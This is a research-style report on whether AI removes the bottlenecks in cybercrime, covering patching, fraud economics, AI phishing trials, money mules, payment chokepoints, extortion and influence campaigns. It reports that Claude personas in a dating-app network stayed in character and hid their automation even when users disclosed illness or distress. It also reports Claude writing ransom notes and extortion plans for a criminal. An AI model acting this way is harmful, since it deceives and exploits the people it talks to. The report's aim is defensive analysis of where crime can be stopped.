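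These data are limited, partly because the period Verizon covered ended five months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Most of the victims were the organisations that intruders found easiest to enter, so the data are weak evidence about a well-run company, where an unknown flaw may be the only way in, or about a spy who wants one ministry's files and can't move on to a weaker victim. Investigators may also fail to recognise an unknown flaw as the cause of a breach, which would make such attacks look rarer than they are.

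Before 2026, then, the difficulty of finding flaws did not limit attacks on most victims, and the NCSC's findings suggest that it still doesn't. Easier discovery probably matters most to attackers who have chosen a well-defended target. If it has begun to matter more widely, Verizon's next report, on the year to October 2026, should show more breaches through flaws that were unknown or only a few days old.

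Patching speed matters in either case, because an intruder can use a two-year-old flaw only where someone has failed to fix it. New discoveries can also harm defenders indirectly, because staff who are installing the resulting updates can't spend that time on older flaws. The thousands of flaws that Project Glasswing has found could therefore leave some organisations more exposed for a while, even if no attacker finds a new flaw independently. Anthropic itself describes the present as a risky interim period in which people discover flaws quickly and patch them slowly.

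Organisations that can't fix every flaw can fix recently exploited ones before those that attackers have left alone for a while. According to Verizon, once attackers have left a known flaw alone for a month, the chance that they will return to it within the next 30 days falls by about half. That chance halves again by three months and again by about nine.

But Verizon thinks this pattern may exist because attackers can develop and maintain only a limited number of exploits at once, and it warns that AI could change that. If agents can keep hundreds of old exploits in use, flaws that defenders had reasonably put off fixing will become dangerous again.

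Faster patching also doesn't protect against stolen passwords. Organisations are even slower to fix weaknesses of that kind. Verizon's research partner found weak passwords and excessive permissions at cloud suppliers, and resolving half of them took almost eight months. Anthropic recommends measures that don't depend on any one patch arriving in time, including a second proof of identity at login and logs detailed enough for defenders to spot an intrusion.

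### Proving that flaws are absent

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property, with another program checking every step of the proof. It can rule out a whole class of flaws, whereas patching removes them one at a time. Most software isn't verified this way because the proofs take so much labor. The proof for seL4, the small core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

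AI could lower the cost of formal verification, because models can write the proofs. In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Kleppmann (2025) expects this to make formal verification mainstream. He would rather have a model prove that its code is correct than have people review it.

Having AI models write proofs about software could relieve the shortage of human reviewers. A person has to investigate a suspected flaw because the model may be wrong about it. Kleppmann explains that it doesn't matter if a model sometimes writes nonsense when writing proofs, because a proof checker automatically rejects any invalid proof and makes the model try again. Proofs would also make many future patches unnecessary by ruling out memory errors, in which a program reads or writes parts of memory it shouldn't. In Verizon's data, 89% of organisations had memory flaws to fix that attackers have exploited.

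Each proof covers only the property and conditions that it states. For example, a proof might show that programs built from a certain library, a piece of code that many programs reuse, cannot crash with a memory error if their inputs stay under a set size and they do only one thing at a time. It would not cover larger inputs, programs that do several things at once, or flaws that give the wrong person access without causing a crash. In Verizon's data, 85% of organisations had access control flaws to fix. People still have to decide which properties are worth proving, because the checker cannot determine whether a proved statement is the one that users need.

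Formally verifying even a small program still takes a lot of resources. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* suggests starting with widely used programs of under 200,000 lines and planning from the start how users will adopt the verified code. It recommends other measures for larger programs and when results are needed sooner. *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, by the formal methods company Galois, is more optimistic and argues that security may eventually stop depending on patching flaws before attackers exploit them.

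Proofs help least with getting fixes installed. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Security Priorities* that distribution, cost and a lack of organisational capacity can delay or prevent the use of fixes that already exist. A verified library faces the same obstacles. About 9% of the exploited flaws in Verizon's scanning records, some 47 million instances, seem likely to stay unfixed indefinitely, and a proof about a newer version doesn't protect a machine that never receives that version.

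## Fraud: messages, conversations and trust

A fraudster doesn't need to exploit a software flaw if the victim agrees to send the money. The fraudster has to reach people, hold their attention, gain their trust and get them to pay. Agents have made it cheap to reach people and keep them talking, and in one small trial an AI partner gained more trust than human partners did. Offenders still use people when a victim wants to see someone live, and for the last stage of persuading a victim to make a large payment.

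### The cost of a conversation

Many frauds used to be limited mainly by the fraudster's time. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley (2012) asked why scammers who lie about everything else in an email mention a country that many readers associate with scams. In one online catalogue of scam emails, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the promised money and another 34% named a different West African country.

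His answer was that the absurd story saves work. An email costs almost nothing to send, but somebody has to deal with each reply, and many people who answer a plausible email would see through the scam before paying. A story that only the most gullible believe draws few replies from anyone else.

Let d be the share of people who would eventually pay, G the net profit from one of them and C the cost of pursuing someone who never pays. Herley shows that pursuing everybody is profitable only if

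d > C / (G + C)

Suppose a victim yields $2,000 and a wasted conversation costs $20 of the scammer's time. To break even, the scammer needs about one person in 100 to be a potential payer. If an agent can hold the conversation for 20 cents, one in 10,000 is enough.

When payers are rarer than that, the scammer has to choose whom to pursue but can't easily tell who is gullible. In one of Herley's examples, potential victims become ten times rarer and the scammer finds about a thousand times fewer of them. Rarity alone explains a factor of ten. The other factor of a hundred comes from the scammer having to be much choosier and so missing most of the people who would have paid.

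In the model, how choosy the scammer should be depends on (1 − d)/d × C/G, so a tenfold drop in the cost of conversations offsets a tenfold fall in d. In the same example, that drop in cost would let the scammer find about a hundred times more victims. The example is extreme, with one potential victim per million people and a crude way of picking them, but it shows how fraud could grow by a larger factor than costs fall.

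In *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, Schneier and Raghavan (2023) expected language models to have this effect. They argued that the work of persuading people limited scams more than the number of replies did, and that a subtler, more flexible scammer could deceive far more people. Herley had also thought that a less outlandish email would attract more people who would eventually pay, and that it was less profitable only because of the extra conversations that led nowhere.

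Even if agents make conversation cheap, scammers still need a filter when a person has to take over at the end, because C then includes that person's time. But an agent can do the filtering by talking to everyone who replies and passing on only the most promising. This weakens Herley's proposed defence of wasting scammers' time with plausible people who will never pay, because these decoys cost the scammer little unless they reach a human worker.

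### Reaching people

Two trials compared phishing emails written by AI with ones written by human experts. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested 101 people, mostly recruited through universities, who expected marketing emails. An AI tool searched the web for information about each target and wrote a personal email. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested 7,741 employees of a German university. The table shows how many people clicked the link.

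| Email | Heiding and colleagues | Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 12% | 4.1% (human-written), 3.7% (AI-written) |
| Personalised by AI | 54% | 10.0% |
| Personalised by AI, with human corrections | 56% | Not tested |
| Written by a human expert | 54% | 24.2% |

The tie between AI and experts in the 2024 trial is limited evidence that they are equally effective. Each group had only about 25 people, so a result of 54% could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 70%. The expert email was also a single message written to suit the whole group, while the AI tailored each of its emails, so the trial didn't test AI against an expert who did the same.

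In the German trial, an expert spent seven minutes tailoring each email and got more than twice the AI's click rate. But the expert's 100 emails took 11 hours and 40 minutes and got 24 clicks, or about 29 minutes per click. The AI campaign got 330 clicks for about $150, or 45 cents each. The AI is therefore more useful to an offender who will take any victim, though an expert may still do better against a particular person. Czybik and colleagues used models run on their own machines, and stronger models might narrow the gap in click rates.

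Personalisation by AI reportedly almost tripled the click rate, but part of that increase comes from differences in who received the emails. Most recipients of generic emails had no public information online. Among those who had some, about 7% clicked on the generic AI email and 5% on the human one, so personalisation raised clicks by a factor of 1.5 to 2. Each of these rates comes from only about 300 people. The university had warned its staff about the exercise, which probably reduced clicks, but it let the emails past its spam filter, which increased them.

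Personal details make a fraudulent message more persuasive only if they are accurate. In *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), 180 American workers read AI-written emails that they knew were simulated. Their odds of saying they would click rose 28% with each added level of detail about their work, but wrong or vague details made them suspicious.

Clicking a link is also only an early step towards making a payment. In *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), 684 people received AI-written phishing emails; 12.7% clicked and only 5.1% went on to enter data. Message trials therefore show that AI has made it easy to start a fraud, but they provide little evidence of how many people will lose money.

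### Holding attention and gaining trust

Romance-baiting scams depend on much longer contact. The offender befriends or courts someone online for weeks or months, then steers them into a fake investment. Many of these scams operate from compounds in Southeast Asia where trafficked people are forced to do the work. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 145 insiders, most of them low-level workers who had survived trafficking.

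In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff contacted victims and built trust with them. The other 13% did everything else, including management, technology and getting the large payments. All 34 insiders interviewed about AI said that workers used ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. None described AI running the whole trust-building stage. Insiders said that forced labour was still cheaper than paying for the models.

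Gressel and colleagues then tested whether an agent could do this work. For a week, 22 people texted with two partners they believed to be human, one of whom was an AI agent. They had to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. The agent persuaded ten people (46%), while the human partners persuaded four (18%). Participants also reported trusting the agent more.

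The comparison favoured the agent in some ways, since the human partners were university staff with six hours of training, while real scammers may have months of practice. The two partners also recommended different apps for different reasons, so one request may have been more attractive. Getting a free app is a small favour compared with handing over savings, and real victims have no obligation to keep chatting. The trial is good evidence that an agent, even one using the models of early 2025, can sustain a friendship for a week, but weak evidence that it beats a professional fraudster.

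Participants accepted simple excuses when the agent forgot a name or introduced itself twice. Once the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified it. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. The result may also mean that a timely warning would help some people reconsider what they had noticed, though the trial didn't test this.

### A dating network with hired people

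By 2026, at least one operator had automated conversation on a large scale. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a China-based studio that ran more than 20 dating apps for users in the United States and advertised the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April, more than 4,700 AI personas running on Claude sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people. Writing that many by hand would have taken about 350 people, each sending one message a minute for eight hours a day.

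The studio made money by limiting how much users could match and chat, then selling them coins to do more. The personas followed a fixed sequence of conversational stages and had instructions never to admit they were automated. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, the model's reasoning identified the harm, including when users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, but the model stayed in character.

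The studio still hired people, roughly one gig worker for every three AI personas that users saw. These workers made live video calls and followed users on social media, which the personas couldn't do. Their chats were partly automated, with another AI model suggesting three replies and the worker picking one. The studio paid them for each message, call and follow. If the mix of workers and personas across all profiles matched the mix that users saw, the studio had around 1,600 workers.

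Live presence was therefore worth paying for, but it was easy to hire. One call could also support many automated conversations, because a user who had seen one real person on the app had less reason to doubt the others. This makes live presence a weaker limit on fraud than if every victim demanded a call from every persona.

Anthropic gives no figures for the studio's revenue or for how many users would have left without the calls. The case shows which tasks the operator thought needed people, but it doesn't prove that the fraud would have failed without them. The operator hired them partly because Claude couldn't appear on video, so an operator with other software might have needed fewer people.

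The deception was also hard to recognise from a single chat, which looked like ordinary role-play or companionship. AI developers have a better chance of stopping such a network by looking for patterns across accounts, and app stores by examining the apps and their publishers. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with Apple, Google and other AI developers.

### Whether live presence will stay hard

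Other offenders already use software that replaces the caller's face with someone else's in real time. At least three quarters of the insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI described such tools, including their use in brief video calls meant to reassure victims. *Deepfake Crypto Scams* (Stone, 2026) describes a ring whose victims saw an AI-made face on video calls. Hong Kong police, who broke up the ring in October 2024, said it had taken more than $46 million.

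In July 2026, the news agency AFP reported on a woman who believed she was in a relationship with a Dubai prince after live video calls with an impostor. According to Geo News' *AI romance scam impersonating Dubai prince ensnares victims* (2026), she paid 100,000 pesos ($1,625) for a supposed marriage certificate. South China Morning Post's *Fake Dubai prince scam* (2026), which carries the same AFP story, attributes such calls to real-time face-swapping.

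A face swap lets any available worker play any persona on a video call, whatever the worker looks like. The worker still has to move and speak throughout the call, so it takes up their time. These cases don't show an agent conducting a live video call alone.

Voices are easier to automate. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 16 recorded openings of scam calls to 22 listeners, who correctly identified the voice as human or AI only 37.5% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%. Most listeners took six of the eight AI recordings for human and five of the eight human ones for AI. The study used few voices, and each recording lasted only 10 to 15 seconds, so it doesn't show whether an AI voice would stay convincing through a long call. But the paper cites earlier experiments in which automated callers obtained sensitive information.

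Software can detect fakes that people miss. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) tested a video identity check that asks people to perform random movements. The check missed 2 of 72 face-swap attacks and rejected 4 of 36 genuine sessions. Overall, the movements raised the chance that the detector scored a random attack as more suspicious than a random genuine session, from 88% when people held still to 99% when they moved. But some kinds of movement helped little, and one made detection worse against one of the two face-swapping tools.

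With six participants and two tools, the trial is too small to show how well such checks would work against the next generation of fakes. Firc and colleagues recommend testing the checks again as the tools change. Banks and dating platforms can run these checks, but a person on a video call with a supposed lover usually can't.

A check for live presence also wouldn't have exposed the gig workers in the dating network, because they were real people. It can show that somebody is there, or that the face is their own, but not that they are honest. Live presence is therefore likely to remain an obstacle for fraudsters for some time without reliably protecting their victims. Stone recommends checking the request through a channel that the scammer doesn't control. This works well when the scammer imitates a relative or an employer, because the victim can call the real person on a known number. It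 is harder when the victim has only known the person online, and then a friend or a bank may have to raise doubts.

### Getting the victim to pay

In the scam compounds, workers who had gained a victim's trust had to pass the victim to senior specialists. The specialists used small early "profits" to make the investment look real, then pressed for larger sums. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that specialists had to improvise and read the victim's emotions closely at this stage, and that a mistake could ruin weeks of preparation.

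The last reason is weaker when an agent does the weeks of preparation, because losing that work wastes little money. The size of the payments may be a stronger reason to keep a person. If a specialist raises the chance of a $50,000 payment by ten percentage points, their work is worth $5,000 per victim, far more than a few hours' wages in most places. Gressel and colleagues expect people to keep this stage even if agents take over everything before it.

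If so, the specialists' time limits how much the fraud can grow. In the Myanmar division, about 260 workers found and prepared victims, while only some of the other 40 people handled the large payments. Replacing the 260 with agents could cut costs and reduce the need for a compound that police can raid. It wouldn't increase the number of paying victims unless the specialists could handle more of them, though the specialists could choose richer victims.

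The dating network avoided the final persuasion stage by making small sales that nobody had to talk users into individually. This stage is therefore a bottleneck mainly for frauds that seek large sums.

Even a persuaded victim may not lose money. For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers, and 12 clicked. One of the 12, an 85-year-old retired physician, said he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank had declined the transaction. In Herley's model, a declined transaction counts as a failure for the fraudster, who has put in the effort and gained nothing.

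### Why loss figures can't isolate AI

The FBI's 2025 Internet Crime Report, published in April 2026, has a section on AI for the first time. According to Stone, 22,364 complaints to the FBI in 2025 mentioned AI, with reported losses of almost $893 million. More than $632 million of that was from investment fraud. The average loss was about $40,000 per complaint.

These figures depend on what victims noticed and reported. Someone who never suspects that an AI wrote the messages won't mention it, and the voice study suggests that many people can't tell. If workers in a scam compound use ChatGPT every day, nearly every loss they cause involves AI, but few of their victims would know.

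The $893 million is therefore probably far below the total losses from frauds that involved AI. It could exceed the losses that AI caused, because some of those victims would have lost the same money to a fraudster who didn't use AI. A complaint that mentions AI counts the same whether the scammer used it to correct a message's grammar, which may add little to the damage, or to hold thousands of conversations, which may add a great deal.

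Measuring AI's share of fraud losses would require comparing similar frauds committed with and without it. Changes in total losses can't isolate AI's effect, because the number of offenders, the amount of money people hold online and victims' willingness to report can change at the same time.

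## Getting the money out

A thief with the password to someone's bank account, or an intruder with a copy of a customer database, still has to turn it into money. That depends on other people and companies, many of whom don't know they are helping a criminal. Offenders can also buy help from other criminals. *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization*, by Thomas, Huang and colleagues, describes internet crime as increasingly dependent on a loose federation of specialists who sell services to one another.

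| What the offender has | What still has to happen | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| A stolen bank password | Money has to leave the account in a way the bank can't reverse | The victim's bank, the mule's bank, the firm that sends the money on |
| Stolen data | The victim has to pay for secrecy, or another criminal has to buy the data | The victim, and the exchange that turns cryptocurrency into ordinary money |
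| A deceived victim who is ready to pay | The payment has to reach an account that the offender controls | The victim's bank, the receiving bank or exchange |
| Customers for counterfeit goods | Somebody has to accept their cards | The seller's bank, the card network, the payment processor |

### Why a stolen password isn't money

Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, argued that passwords were not the bottleneck in thefts from American consumers' bank accounts. They start from Regulation E, a US rule that limits a consumer's loss from a fraudulent electronic transfer to $50. Most banks refund the whole amount.

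Banks must be able to reverse any transfer that needs only a password, or to work out afterwards who made it. Otherwise, dishonest customers could send their own money to a second account, report a theft and collect a refund. For payments that they can't reverse, banks and transfer firms require more than a password. A cash withdrawal needs a card and a PIN at a machine with a camera, and a Western Union transfer needs a personal visit, identification and a signature.

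Stealing small sums still carries a risk of being noticed. If a thief takes $10,000 in a thousand transfers of $10, and each has an independent probability p of being noticed, the chance that none is noticed is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. For that chance to reach one half, p has to be below 0.07%. An agent could easily make the transfers, but each one would add to the risk.

A password thief therefore needs a money mule. The thief sends stolen money to the mule's account. The mule, who often believes the job is legitimate, keeps a commission and forwards the rest by an irreversible method. In Florêncio and Herley's example, the thief takes $9,000 and the mule keeps 10%.

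| | Before anyone discovers the fraud | After the bank reverses the first transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Account holder | −$9,000 | $0 |
| Mule | +$900 | −$8,100 |
| Thief | +$8,100 | +$8,100 |

The thief gains exactly what the mule loses. If the mule can't repay the money, one of the banks bears the loss. Florêncio and Herley concluded that thieves really steal from mules, though in the abstract of the journal version of *Is Everything We Know About Password Stealing Wrong?* (2012), they write only that their reasoning "suggests" this.

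Mules were much scarcer than passwords. Researchers who observed one network of infected computers found 8,310 stolen bank passwords in ten days, or about 303,000 a year. According to a journalist who had interviewed more than 150 mules, most received only one transfer. Using every password from that network would therefore have taken around 300,000 mules a year. Florêncio and Herley also quote Cisco's estimate that there could be as many as 10,000 stolen credentials for each available mule.

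The stage with the smallest capacity limits the number of thefts, so stealing more passwords would hardly have led to more thefts, although thieves could have chosen richer accounts. Florêncio and Herley point out that making passwords harder to steal might not reduce the harm either, because thieves already had far more passwords than they could use.

Banks' success in recovering money supports the argument. Florêncio and Herley list five thefts from American businesses and a charity. Criminals took about $5.0 million in total, and banks blocked or reversed about $4.0 million of the transfers. The press had covered all five cases, so they may not be typical.

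Criminals' asking prices are weaker evidence. Sellers offered bank credentials for at most about 5% of the money in the accounts. Florêncio and Herley reason that nobody would give up the rest if they could easily empty the accounts themselves. But they warn that researchers had seen advertisements but no completed sales, and that many sellers may have been lying. Low prices could therefore partly reflect buyers' fear of getting fake credentials.

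The argument also covers only American consumers whose passwords thieves have used. Small businesses had no such guarantee of a refund. When a fraudster persuades someone to send money, the victim authorises the payment, just as a mule does, so the bank has less reason to reverse it. An agent that persuades people may therefore be worth more to a thief than one that steals passwords, although the thief still needs an account to receive the money.

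### The banks behind spam

A criminal business that sells to the public must accept card payments from thousands of customers, so it can't rely on mules who each handle one transfer. Around 2010, much of the world's spam advertised unlicensed medicines, counterfeit software and imitation luxury goods. Independent advertisers brought in customers, typically for 40% of each medicine sale, while a central organisation called an affiliate programme took the payments and supplied the goods.

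When a customer pays by card, the seller's bank requests the money from the customer's bank through a network such as Visa. If the customer later disputes the payment and the seller has disappeared, the seller's bank is liable. Many banks therefore refuse risky sellers. Banks that accept them charge higher fees and commonly hold back 10% of the revenue for three to six months.

*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) builds on a 2011 study by several of the same researchers, who followed spam from the email to the payment. In the earlier study, they placed 76 orders with advertised shops and worked with their card issuer to find out which banks received the money. Just three banks handled payments for the sites advertised in more than 95% of the spam.

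There was reason to act against payments both because of the number of providers and because a lost bank was hard to replace. A seller could replace a blocked web address within minutes for a few dollars, but losing a bank could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars in withheld revenue, and finding another took weeks. Payment was therefore a chokepoint, even if taking a payment was quick and easy while a seller's account stayed open.

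Defenders could see from the concentration where to intervene, but not how sellers would respond. McCoy and colleagues followed 40 affiliate programmes over two years, 25 selling medicines and 15 selling software. They attempted 676 orders, of which 429 succeeded. Meanwhile, brand owners began making their own test purchases and complaining to the card networks about the accounts that received the money. According to Krebs on Security (2012), a network would pass the complaint to the seller's bank, which had to contest it, prevent further sales of that kind, or face escalating fines.

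In the data, almost every account that received a complaint disappeared within 30 days. McCoy and colleagues then compared what sellers did after losing an account that had received a complaint with what they did after losing one that had not.

| Where the next successful purchase went | 185 lost accounts without a complaint | 48 lost accounts with a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Same bank | 36% | 10% |
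| Different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No later purchase succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints clearly pushed sellers towards new banks. Whether they stopped sales is less clear, because the share of cases with no later successful purchase was almost the same in both groups. In one respect, though, the comparison understates the effect of complaints. It includes only accounts that had already stopped working, and many of the 48 accounts might have stayed open without a complaint.

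Among software sellers, no later purchase succeeded for six of the 16 accounts that drew complaints (38%), compared with 18% of those without complaints. For medicine sellers, the figures were 13% and 18%. With only 16 accounts, chance could explain the difference for software, but the sellers' own messages also suggest that the software trade was collapsing. One programme told its advertisers in November 2011 that it was closing while it looked for a new bank. About two months later, a forum member wrote, "All OEM affiliate programs have closed". "OEM" was the trade's term for counterfeit software.

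Two other things complicate the finding. A Latvian bank that had processed some of the software payments was caught up in a banking crisis in the same month as the main campaign of complaints. A purchase may also have failed because the seller recognised the buyer as an investigator, not because the seller had no bank.

McCoy and colleagues attribute the stronger effect on software to the persistence of one large software company. It complained about all the programmes and went after each new account they opened, so a bank had little to gain by accepting them. The complaints about medicines were less comprehensive, and the medicine trade was larger, more sophisticated and more profitable.

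### What displacement cost the sellers

The surviving sellers adapted, but many of their precautions drove customers away. Some demanded identification from new buyers to keep investigators out. One advertiser said only about 10% of orders were going through. Other programmes accepted only existing customers, whose repeat orders could make up 30% of sales. Two software programmes stopped selling the complaining company's products and kept their banks.

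Sellers also took greater risks with the banks they had. In 2010, close to 90% of medicine payments carried the correct label for that type of business. By 2012, almost half of the medicine payments from the previous eight months carried a false label, which could bring large fines. Some software sellers tried PayPal or Bitcoin instead, apparently without success. Shoppers who find a payment method inconvenient can buy elsewhere.

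Enforcement also became harder over time. McCoy (2016) reported that criminal payment processors had built systems to reject test purchases while letting real customers through, and shared lists of suspected investigators. Brand owners could still complain, but only after completing a purchase.

The two years of data therefore show both displacement and a cost to offenders. A test purchase cost the investigators tens of dollars, while a seller who lost a bank could forfeit more than $1 million in withheld revenue. Assessing action against a money-laundering network also requires measuring displacement and cost, because the amount police seize doesn't show whether the network's customers stopped, or how long they needed to find a replacement and what it charged them.

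### Extortion with an agent

Extortionists have an advantage over illegal shops because their victims can't switch to a competitor. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude to steal data and threaten to publish it. The operation potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

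After the theft, Claude used the stolen financial records to decide how much to demand, and wrote each victim a ransom note with a deadline of two or three days. Most demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin. Claude also drew up "profit plans" that compared extorting the organisation with selling the data or blackmailing individuals whose details were in it. An agent was already planning the cash-out in 2025, but in the cases Anthropic reported a year later, people still took charge of making money from the stolen data.

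Anthropic doesn't say whether any of the victims paid. If all 17 had received demands in that range, the total would have been between $1.3 million and $8.5 million. Murray and colleagues estimated that victims pay in 30% of technically successful ransomware attacks on small businesses. At that rate, about five of the 17 would have paid, and the criminal would have received roughly $0.4 million to $2.6 million. The 30% rate may not apply here, because these victims still had their data and would have been paying only for a promise of secrecy.

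An agent might persuade a larger share of victims to pay by setting a price each can afford or finding the documents that would embarrass them most. But it can't prove that the criminal will keep a promise to delete the data. Victims' willingness to pay for that promise could limit extortion even when agents make the theft and negotiation almost free. Organisations have less to lose if they store fewer sensitive records, and their lawyers and insurers can advise them on whether paying is likely to help.

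The extortionists who demand Bitcoin also avoid the password thief's main problem. The victim authorises the payment and no bank can reverse it, so they don't need a mule to make it final. They still have to turn the Bitcoin into ordinary money or find someone who accepts it. An exchange that checks its customers and can freeze their accounts may be able to stop the money at that point.

The 2026 cases show the same gap between demands and income. Anthropic reports that the Russian-speaking criminal who later attacked about 30 AI companies had taken roughly 26 gigabytes of data from an earlier victim and wanted between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it, from the victim or from other criminals, but it doesn't report a payment. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies that the affiliate had broken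 into and extorted. The affiliate may have sought such small sums because larger ones were hard to get, or because they were easy extra money.

Criminals can use some stolen property without turning it into money. During one intrusion, ShinyHunters affiliates stole a credential for a victim's AI account, then used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The account gave them computing power directly, so there was no payment to them that a bank or exchange could stop. AI developers and their customers can guard against this misuse by watching for unusual activity and cancelling stolen credentials.

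Anthropic judges that agents make attacks cheaper but leave the potential payoff largely unchanged, so crime can grow even if cashing out gets no easier.

### False identities and automated accounts

If agents could supply as many bank and exchange accounts as offenders wanted, they would remove part of the limit that Florêncio and Herley described. Criminals have begun to use AI for this. The August 2025 report describes someone who used Claude to build parts of a service selling synthetic (at least partly invented) identities. Another person used Claude to run a shop that checked and resold stolen payment cards. Both services were meant for other offenders, so improving either one could help many frauds at once.

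According to the September 2026 report, the criminal who attacked the AI companies automated the process of opening accounts at exchanges and online marketplaces, including the identity checks, and kept the verified accounts for later operations. This is the clearest sign in Anthropic's reports that automation is making it easier to cash out. However, Anthropic doesn't say how many accounts the criminal opened, how long they lasted or whether any of them moved stolen money.

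How long each account lasts matters as much as how many accounts there are. The money that gets through is roughly the number of accounts, times the number of transfers each handles before the bank freezes it, times the average size of a transfer. Ten accounts that each handle five transfers of $1,000 move $50,000. If automation increases the number of accounts to 100, they move $500,000. If the bank then starts freezing each account after its first transfer, the total falls to $100,000, and the offender loses almost 90% of the gain from automation.

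Banks and exchanges have a second chance to stop a false customer who has passed the identity check. Accounts opened by one automated process may also resemble each other, so finding one could expose the rest. But an offender with many spare accounts loses less when a bank freezes one, and could plan to use each for a single transfer.

Agents could also ease the limit by recruiting mules. Florêncio and Herley describe recruitment as persuasion, usually with a story about working from home. In the trial by Gressel and colleagues, an agent persuaded more people to install an app than the human partners did, so a similar agent might be able to recruit mules cheaply. Cheap recruitment would matter more than faster password theft, but this possibility is inferred from a small trial in which the agent asked for a much smaller favour. Banks could also still inspect each mule's account, and only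 a limited number of people would believe such an offer.

A fraud that already has an easy way of getting paid can grow faster once AI removes a different obstacle. North Korean operatives have long used false identities to get remote jobs at American technology companies and earn money for the regime. Anthropic says the main bottleneck used to be the years of training they needed, and that AI has removed it. Operatives who can't write basic code without AI now pass technical interviews and keep their jobs. The employer pays them a salary, which attracts less suspicion than a sudden transfer from a stranger's account. The employer also has the best chance to intervene, by checking who it hires and who actually does the work.

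These cases suggest that AI is making it cheaper to prepare for a cash-out, but they don't show how much more money offenders are receiving. A bank or exchange could measure this better than an AI developer by tracking how many automatically opened accounts pass its checks, how much money goes through them before it freezes them, and how much it recovers.

The difficulty of cashing out can also protect only against offenders who want money. Florêncio and Herley suggested that the shift from hacking for sport to hacking for profit was good news, because banks had centuries of experience with fraud and getting away with money was far harder than breaking things.

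## Influence campaigns, weapons and biology

A propagandist, a missile builder and someone who wants to start an epidemic can all succeed without turning their work into money. AI can help all three with writing, coding or planning, but the propagandist still needs an audience, and the other two still have to make something physical that works.

### Propaganda without an audience

An influence campaign tries to change what people believe while hiding who is behind it. Anthropic describes nine such cases in its September 2026 report. In one, a French digital advertising agency used Claude to write or rewrite stories for about 70 invented news websites. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, under the names of journalists who didn't exist. A person writing two articles a day would need about 18 working years to produce that many. The agency also ran an account on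 X for each site, and more than 250 other fake accounts to promote the articles.

The agency could produce as much text as it wanted and take either side of a dispute, depending on who was paying, but most of the articles that Anthropic identified drew little visible response from real people.

Anthropic rates these campaigns on the Breakout Scale from the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. The scale has six categories and measures how far material spreads beyond where it first appeared. Anthropic rated eight of the nine cases and put none in the top two categories.

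| Category | How far the material spread in Anthropic's cases | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| One | It stayed in one community on one platform | 1 (posts about Kenyan politics) |
| Two | It appeared on the campaign's own sites and accounts, with no sign of reaching further | 3 (including the 70 news websites) |
| Three | It appeared on several platforms, but without evidence of broad public attention | 3 (including invented news videos for rural Bangladesh) |
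| Four | A radio station broadcast it daily and local news outlets carried it | 1 (Central African Republic) |

For the campaign in Category Four, a Russian-speaking operator in Bangui used Claude to write pro-Russian material for Radio Lengo Songo, a local station. According to an investigation that Anthropic cites, the Russian mercenary group Wagner had created and funded the station in 2017. Claude also drafted employment contracts and criteria for scoring the staff's articles, but the station had a frequency, employees and listeners before the operator used Claude.

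The contrast suggests that distribution matters more than the amount of material, although the two campaigns also differed in country, medium and sponsor. A Category Four rating shows that the material went on air but doesn't measure whether listeners believed it. An established outlet also doesn't guarantee a large audience for each item. In the case Anthropic left unrated, people working for Russian state media used Claude as an editor, and one of the posts Anthropic could trace had about 2,000 views.

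Anthropic sees campaigns while people are preparing them, but not after they go live. It also stopped several before they could build an audience, so their low engagement may partly reflect early bans. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) notes that other platforms have given the same caveat about engagement, so the pattern is less likely to be peculiar to Claude. But a campaign that reached a large audience undetected would be missing from every company's report.

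Some operators can also succeed without a mass audience. A Turkish company sold access to a political campaign platform with about a thousand fake accounts, aimed mainly at Malaysia. Its dashboards recorded millions of views for one official's account, and one request was for a million artificial views in support of the prime minister. Such a company could earn money from a campaign that persuades nobody, as long as its client believes the figures.

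Some influence operations are aimed at only a few people. One that Anthropic links to officials of the United Arab Emirates wrote testimony for two speakers at the UN Human Rights Council. Anthropic's overview says testimony was delivered there, but its account of the case says it couldn't confirm that the material reached its intended audience. Another operation impersonated a real activist in conversations with his contacts, who already trusted him. Social media companies and broadcasters are well placed to block the distribution of mass campaigns, while an institution that hears testimony can ask who wrote it and who paid for it.

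### Weapons software and physical tests

Anthropic's report also covers six cases of work on conventional weapons, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In four of them, people used Claude to develop software or specifications for weapons. They already had access to the hardware and knew how to work with it.

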